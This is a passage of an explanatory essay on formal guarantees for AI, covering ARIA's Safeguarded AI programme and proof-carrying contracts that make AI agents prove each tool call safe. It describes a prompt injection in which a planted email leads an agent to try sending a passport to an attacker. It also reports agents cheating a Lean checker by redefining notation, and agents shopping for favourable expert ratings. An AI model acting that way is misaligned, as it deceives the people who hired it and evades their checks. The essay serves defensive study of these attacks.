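Andrew Dickson's objection that proofs concern models and not the world applies to this framework too. Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be vague and still true. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature or using complete data about the starting conditions. Dickson also thought the framework's supporters were promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, answered that the specification may contain probabilities and that the approach does not require a rate of zero. The paper supports his answer, since it allows for an upper bound on the probability of harm.

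Zac Hatfield-Dodds, then a researcher at Anthropic, attended the workshop where the framework took shape and turned down an offer to be a co-author. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that nobody can reason formally about the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. Ammann largely agrees, but says the framework doesn't require this because it applies proofs to the world model and not to the network.

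His comment on her reply is harder to answer. He complains that supporters limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. He finds it laughable to claim that anyone can build models both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. He also says that runtime monitoring, which checks for signs that the model is wrong, is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

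The defenders have the better argument on monitoring. Their guarantee holds only if the model is right, so it makes sense to check the model during operation. But the objection does show that the word "guaranteed" is misleading. One commenter who works on the approach said the name is a misnomer if the method is only one layer of protection among several.

The complaint about domains is largely justified, and Ammann's own concessions support it. She writes that the approach is not a cure-all for AI risks and isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It is also less suitable wherever results depend on individual people's behaviour. It suits electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that science understands well. Even there, a cautious specification can exclude useful things. For DNA synthesis, she describes a test that clears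 a sequence only if it could not help a virus enter human cells, and admits that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. She would therefore use the test to flag sequences, and refuse a flagged sequence only if no antibody can neutralise the threat.

Yet Ammann also wants to use the framework for AIs that are too dangerous to talk to because they may be able to manipulate people. Another commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, and how much useful work such an AI could still do if it could only answer questions with a single provable answer. Somebody suggested assuming that people are safe if they receive fewer than N bits from the AI, but pointed out that nobody knows a good value for N and that the AI's response time could reveal extra bits. With this restriction, the framework can contain a manipulative AI, but the AI can only solve well-defined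 problems and can't act as a general assistant.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of formal tools that extend current practice. He said he would love to see a demonstration prove him wrong, but he considers the framework vaporware until one does. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was already funding projects to test the framework.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. According to Ammann's plan, its original thesis of early 2024 had two aims. The first was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use this success to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals. One part of the programme would develop tools for writing models and proofs, a second would train AI to use them,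 and a third would apply the tools and the trained AI to real problems.

The first year went roughly to plan. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised £14.2 million for teams to write the tools' software (*ARIA*, 2025). In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine research teams would work on methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees in safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

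In November 2025 ARIA cancelled most of the second part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been better than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon do the work anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

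It then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round teams could finish their work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. This undermines the gatekeeper more than any mathematical difficulty does. A gatekeeper protects people only if nobody can use the AI without it, and anyone can run an openly available model on their own computer. In the plan, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient.

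ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years. The agency presents the change as normal because it appoints programme directors for fixed terms. Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

Dalrymple's own views had changed too. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel, and said that the programme still works on this principle. But he no longer expects the world to agree that everyone must use AI that way. He also thinks AI is much more likely to turn out well than he once did. Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, quotes him as saying in a dialogue from early 2026 that natural language is the most effective way to tell language models how to behave. The 2024 ranking places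 a specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets only at level 2. He hasn't contradicted the paper, because he was talking about how to train an AI, not how to prove something about it. But he now relies more on an AI's good character, which the framework was supposed to make unnecessary. He still called the remaining risk, which he put at 5 to 8 per cent, unacceptable.

So far the programme has mostly produced groundwork. In ARIA's example of a successful project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their work mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now building and testing AI systems for these uses with companies. The Cognitive Revolution also mentions Kolm, an early version of a database for proofs that works with Lean, and predicts usable tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due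 to finish. None of this is yet the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, and ARIA gave up its most direct route to one when it cancelled the second round of physical projects.

Ammann's plan includes work on the problem of wording the specification. ARIA is funding research on software that shows people surprising consequences of a draft, and on how to consult the people the specification will affect. The plan leaves open how to define harm.

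ARIA has turned to computer security for its applications and is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which makes the case for the work, describes projects that run in eight-week sprints so that the teams can keep adjusting their goals to what AI can do. These contracts are back at level 3. Engineers can write down exactly a rule such as "The agent cannot open a file outside this folder", but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the agent's work won't hurt anyone.

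## Proof-carrying contracts for AI agents

A rule that keeps an AI agent inside one folder is exact enough to enforce, and people can write similar rules about budgets, documents and bookings. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes a way to hold an agent to such rules even if it is dishonest or has been hijacked. The agent can plan freely, but to use a tool, for example to book a hotel, it must attach a proof that the call keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

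Proof-carrying contracts for AI agents apply proof-carrying code to single actions. The agent, or a separate AI prover working for it, doesn't have to prove anything about the whole plan or the agent's reasoning.

A person might use an Airlock to control their own assistant, which can make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in a web page. If they hire an agent from a company whose interests differ from theirs, both sides sign the same formal contract, and anyone may host the Airlock, because a secure processor can report which software is running. Hardware plays a smaller role here than in the 2023 proposal, but the parties still depend on that report. It can be false, as when the Caliptra flaw left a chip reporting the fingerprint of firmware it was not running.

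### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, fees included.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a further 300 euros for the agency's fee. It pays the agency once hotels are booked for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the 300 euros to the family.

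Ciliberto and colleagues build such contracts from five elements:

| Term | Meaning | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| State | A record of everything the contract is about, at one moment | Money committed, hotels rated and booked, recipients of the passport, visa status, time |
| Tool | An operation that the agent may request | Rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport, settle |
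| Transition model | The states that may occur while a tool runs | During a booking, the committed total stays the same or rises by the amount of the booking |
| View | The part of the state that the agent can see | Everything except the passport's contents |
| Constraint | A condition that every state must satisfy while the contract runs | The three clauses above |

The model must include every state that can occur, but it may also include states that never occur, so it doesn't have to predict what a tool will do.

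### What the agent must prove

Let v be the agent's current view and C the constraint. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the model, a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′. Before the call runs, the agent must prove its obligation. For every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s),

1. D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
2. C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

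In other words, the agent must establish the call's weakest precondition in every compliant state that it cannot rule out.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a room for 1,000 at a hotel rated 8. The model allows two totals during the call, 900 and 1,900. Neither exceeds the budget of 2,000, and the booking doesn't affect the passport, so the agent can prove the obligation. For a booking of 1,200, the model allows 900 and 2,100. The second total exceeds the budget, so the obligation is false and has no proof, even though the hotel might reject the booking or charge less.

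The agent may not know the exact state, so the obligation covers every state the agent can't rule out. If the view showed only that the total was between 800 and 1,100 euros, the agent could no longer prove that a booking of 1,000 euros is safe, since the total might already be 1,100, even though the true total of 900 leaves enough room. It could still book a room for 900 euros. Hiding information from an agent can therefore prevent it from taking safe actions, because it has to leave a margin for what it can't see.

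Without the first condition, an incomplete model could let unsafe calls through. If the model didn't cover bookings above 5,000 euros, it would admit no state after such a booking, and "every admitted state satisfies C" would be true only because there were no states to check. Requiring at least one admitted state blocks every call that the model doesn't describe.

The state may also change while the agent is writing its proof. The Airlock runs a control routine in the meantime, and the agent's proof must remain valid for a stated number of control steps. In the travel contract nothing raises the committed total between calls, so this is easy. It is harder if the agent rents computers by the minute. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the computers cost at most 2 euros a minute and shutting them down takes up to 5 minutes. The constraint then has to reserve 10 euros for the shutdown:

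bill + 2 × 5 ≤ 100

When the bill is 60, the control routine can wait 10 minutes, because the bill and the reserve will then total at most 90. When the bill is 80, waiting another 10 minutes could bring the total to 110, so the routine shuts the computers down immediately, at a final cost of at most 90. It does this without asking the agent, which may be busy, broken or hostile.

### A request planted in an email

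Many attacks on AI agents use prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In the paper's example, the agent downloads its email, which requires only a trivial proof because downloading changes nothing that the contract restricts. In one message, somebody posing as the visa office asks the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent treats the message as genuine and tries to do so.

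The model of the sending tool allows a state in which that address has received the passport. The constraint permits only the consulate to receive it, so the obligation is false and the Airlock blocks the call, without any part of the system detecting the trick. The check doesn't use the email's text or the agent's reason for sending the passport, so a more convincing message would fail in the same way. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because the Airlock holds the file and never gives the agent its contents.

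An agent that can't prove the required statement might try to change it. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a submitted file could redefine the symbols of the obligation to mean "True" and then prove that. AI agents have already cheated a Lean submission system this way, according to a study that Ciliberto and colleagues cite. To prevent this, the recipient writes the statement, as in proof-carrying code. The Airlock forms it from the signed contract in a way that the agent's notation cannot affect.

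The contract blocks only bookings that violate its terms. If the planted message had told the agent that the family would love a particular hotel, rated 7, at 1,900 euros a night, the agent could have booked it with a valid proof. The contract doesn't prevent conflicts of interest either. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and fails only because the hotel has no rating at first and then gets a 5. With a rating of 7, the booking would have passed, even if a better hotel next door cost half as much.

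### Payment on proof

The agent collects the agency's fee by calling the settlement tool. The tool's model admits no state unless the goal holds, so the first part of the obligation requires a proof that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. In the example, the Airlock rejects the agent's first call because the visa is still pending. After the consulate grants the visa, the same call succeeds and the Airlock pays out the 300 euros. The family doesn't have to approve the payment and can't withhold it.

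Unlike a smart contract, which acts only on its blockchain, the Airlock controls ordinary payments and documents, so it also needs some assurance that its records are true.

The contract does not guarantee that the agent will reach the goal. After spending 900 euros on the first night, the agent may spend 1,000 on the second, which leaves 100 for the third. Both bookings are safe under the contract, but there may be no hotel rated 7 for 100 euros. In that case, the agency loses its fee, and the family gets its 300 euros back but has committed 1,900 to two nights of a trip that may not happen. The consulate could also refuse the visa after the agent has booked everything. The contract does not require the agent to wait for the visa or to book rooms it can cancel.

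### From records to the world

The main theorem states that the constraint holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The theorem's proof is an induction, much like the one for a loop invariant. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraint. Each operation then begins in such a state and passes only through states that its model allows, and the agent's accepted proof shows that all of these states satisfy the constraint too.

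This theorem is about the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its money and its passport. Two further assumptions connect the records to these. Fidelity means that the records stay accurate. Adequacy means that if the records are accurate and satisfy the constraint, the world is safe by the parties' written definition.

For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues work out both. Before the Airlock pays anyone, it reserves the full amount in a ledger, and then it asks the payment company for an instruction with that limit, such as a single-use card. For each payment,

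amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount reserved

Adding this up over all payments shows that total charges never exceed total reservations, which the constraint keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The Airlock must reserve the money before the agent gets a card. Recording it only when a receipt arrived would repeat the mistake of the two cash machines. With 900 euros on the books, the agent could request a card for 1,000 and, before anyone charged it, a second card for 1,000. Both requests would pass the check, and the family could end up paying 2,900 euros.

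The ledger is safe because the Airlock never removes a reservation. Even after a request times out, the company may still make the charge, so the reservation stays. A failed booking can therefore use up part of the budget permanently.

The full guarantee, which holds for every agent, rests on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug like the one in Lean's kernel in July 2026 |
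| The models include every state that can really occur | A cancellation fee raises the committed total during a call whose model doesn't mention fees |
| The contract starts in a compliant state, and the control routine keeps it compliant | Shutting down the rented computers takes longer than the reserve allows |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof is about | Somebody changes the amount after the check |
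| The records stay true of the world | The payment company lets a hotel charge more than the card's limit |
| The constraint is enough for the protection that the parties specified | The clause limits room prices, but the protection covers the whole trip |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also knows the family's card number |

None of these assumptions is about the agent's honesty or intelligence, so an engineer can justify them once for a given system and then let any agent use it. This is the framework's greatest strength. The last assumption makes it possible, because if the agent could pay directly, the models would have to include everything it might do with the card, and almost no call would have a proof.

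Some of the assumptions are promises by other companies. A signed booking confirmation, like a signed sensor reading, can be genuine and still wrong, because the hotel may give the room to someone else. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to list each assumption before signing, with the evidence for it and who is responsible if it fails. They also propose reusable modules, so that the same argument about payments can be reused in many contracts. Someone still has to check that the modules fit together. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a room, so the payment module must also describe what can happen while it is not in use.

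Even if all seven assumptions hold, the contract may not express what the parties want. The travel contract's formal goal requires a hotel on each of three nights but doesn't specify where. An agent could book hotels in Lisbon, Oslo and Athens on consecutive nights and prove that it has earned its fee. The paper gives a similar example, a contract whose flight and hotel don't have to match. It suggests using AI "formalizers" to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for absurd outcomes that the draft allows. If a formalizer showed a family the three-city trip, they would probably notice the problem immediately.

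### The expert's verdict

The ratings clause differs from the other two because nobody can write a formula for "a nice hotel". The parties instead appoint an expert when they sign. In the travel contract, the expert is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews. The parties accept its ratings as correct. The agent has to prove only that the recorded rating is at least 7, so the proof can be valid even if the hotel is bad.

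An expert clause puts an unproved neural network back into the contract, where the parties' wishes are hardest to state. In the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, the clause is a level 2 specification, ordinary language interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect, inside a contract that is otherwise at level 3. It also weakens the protection against planted text. The agent cannot send the passport to the wrong recipient, however many deceptive emails it reads, but a deceptive review can raise a rating, and the Airlock will treat that rating as fact. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model.

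They have a partial defence against an agent that keeps asking until it gets the answer it wants. The Airlock records each verdict, and the same question about the same evidence gets the same answer. But an agent can also try many hotels. Suppose the expert wrongly gives one bad hotel in ten a 7 or more, and the agency earns commission from twenty bad hotels. The chance that at least one of them passes is

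1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

if the errors are independent. An expert that is right nine times out of ten about a typical hotel can therefore be wrong most of the time about the hotel that a self-interested agent ends up booking. New photos may also count as new evidence and allow another attempt, unless the contract restricts this.

The damage is limited, because a fooled expert can let a bad hotel through but can't raise the budget or add a recipient for the passport. This makes expert clauses reasonable for questions of taste, where a mistake means a disappointing night for the family. They would be much riskier in a contract that paid a large sum whenever a model judged a report to be accurate, because the agent would profit directly from deceiving the expert. The authors recommend testing an expert on borderline and hostile examples before signing, and limiting what it reads.

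### Rules without proofs

Companies already control AI agents with policy engines, programs that decide by fixed rules whether to allow a request. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released one for AI agents in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against rules written in a language called Cedar, and blocks any call that no rule permits. A rule might allow bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* starts from the same premise as the Airlock, that the language model should be treated as untrusted and the controls put outside it.

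Cedar has proofs too, but they cover the engine, not each call. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a model of the language in 1,673 lines of Lean, with 5,714 lines of proof. They proved, for example, that a satisfied "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. Customers use a separate program written in Rust. Amazon checks it against the model by running both on millions of random inputs and comparing the results, but doesn't prove that they match. Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and testing found another 21. A typical decision takes about 10 microseconds.

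Because Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, software can analyse the rules as formulas. *Cedar* (2024) describes this translation into logic as sound and complete. The analysis can find a rule that nobody can satisfy, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. It can also find a rule that permits everything, such as one that covers both orders of at least 100 items and orders of fewer than 100. It can compare two versions of a policy too. In one of AWS's examples, a new condition looks like a restriction but permits an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version blocked. These checks help with specification errors, especially now that AI drafts many of the rules from plain English.

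If a Cedar rule fails during evaluation, perhaps because it misspells a field name, the engine leaves it out of the decision, so a "forbid" rule with such an error doesn't block anything. Cedar's validator catches these mistakes in advance, provided that the data match the schema it was given.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that fixed rules are often stricter than necessary. To keep the family within 2,000 euros, a rule might cap each of the three nights at 600. It would reject a plan with one night at 900 and two at 500, although the total is only 1,900. With proofs, the agent may follow any plan within the budget. They also prove that no safe rule with the same information can permit a call whose obligation is false, so the obligation is the least restrictive safe test possible with that information.

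For this contract, however, the argument is weaker than it looks, because a better rule would add the new booking to the running total and compare the sum with 2,000. This test is identical to the obligation, and a policy engine could apply it if the surrounding software supplied the total. The other two clauses are just as easy to check. The authors accept that a policy engine can enforce the exact rule when a program can decide it and somebody has derived it. In such cases, their framework still removes the need to derive the rule or show that it is safe, and it can release a payment on proof of the goal.

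Proofs matter more where the exact rule is hard to find. Jeannin and colleagues needed considerable work to derive the positions from which each piece of advice to a pilot is safe. An agent that could prove its own manoeuvre safe would not need a list of those positions, but it would need the proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues expect the agent to take seconds to prepare a request, and a car at 72 km/h covers 20 metres in one second. The method is therefore better suited to contracts whose conditions are difficult and whose participants can wait than to driving.

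### What people have tried

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and theorems in Lean and published the code, so readers can check that the guarantees follow from the assumptions. They report no experiments, and the conversation with the travel agent is an illustration with schematic proofs. They say tests should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and how much overhead the contracts add compared with other safeguards. The tests must also count completed tasks, they add, because a system can be safe by refusing every call.

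The most similar system with reported measurements is *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), published a month later. It also uses Lean, but the agent supplies no proofs. People write the rules, and a program decides whether to allow each call. The researchers proved once that this program follows the rules exactly, including rules about past events, such as "change an order only after reading it". Unlike Cedar, the program refuses a call if a relevant rule produces an error.

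In a test with simulated customers of shops, airlines and telephone companies, agents without a guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, while agents with LEANGUARD made none. Agents completed 72.7 per cent of their tasks without a guard and 70.9 per cent when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9 per cent when it gave no explanation.

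In a harder test, direct prompt injections succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time without the guard and 5.9 per cent with it. But much of this protection came from forbidding useful work. The researchers had set the guard to let agents read data but change almost nothing, so the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The telephone tasks are better evidence because they seldom required changes. On those tasks, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, and agents completed about 75 per cent of the ordinary tasks with or without it.

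One part of the study suggests that proofs about everyday calls can take little time to find. The researchers took 252 calls that LEANGUARD had refused because of their arguments and had Lean search for a similar call that it could prove the rules permit. Lean found one for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the customer's original method of payment. The agents never received the repairs. The obligations of a proof-carrying contract may also be harder to prove, since they cover hidden information and everything a tool might do.

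Other rule-based guards have produced similar trade-offs, mostly on AgentDojo, which tests whether planted text can redirect agents from their tasks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives revised results for Progent, which checks each tool's name and arguments against a list of privileges. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allows payments only to known recipients, using 20 banking cases with each of two current models.

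| Guard | Successful attacks without and with the guard | Ordinary tasks completed without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD, reading only | 57.9% and 5.9% | 53.1% and 12.5% |
| Progent | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% |
| aiAuthZ | 0% and 0% | 100% and 80% |

The rows come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the guards. In the last row, the models resisted the attack on their own, and the guard changed the scores only by blocking a legitimate first payment to someone new. The choice of rules can matter more than the engine that enforces them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents using the same enforcement engine completed 62.5 per cent of ordinary tasks under a policy based on where data came from, but 33.2 per cent under a stricter policy about where data may flow.

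All these agents were trying to do their job. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a hijacked model by inserting the attacker's call directly, which is closer to the hostile agent that the Airlock is meant to withstand. Unauthorised payments fell from 75 per cent to none and password changes from 87.5 per cent to none, but 18 attacks still succeeded across the whole test.

The alternative is to train a second AI to judge each call. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) reduced successful attacks this way by 40 to 44 per cent compared with simply telling the agent the policy. Such a guard can judge things that no rule describes, but it can also be fooled, like the expert in the travel contract. Companies may therefore want both rules and a guard. In June, Amazon added detectors for prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data to its rule-based gateway, according to AWS's *Amazon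 Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

A check on tool calls also misses harm in what an agent tells people. Sankar and colleagues tested attacks in customer service and travel that did harm through the agent's reply, and 30.2 per cent succeeded with the guard in place, compared with 41 per cent without it. The Airlock can treat a message as a tool call and restrict who receives it and which documents it contains. But to stop the travel agent from telling the family that a noisy hotel is quiet, the contract would need a clause requiring the message to be true, and probably another expert to judge whether it is.
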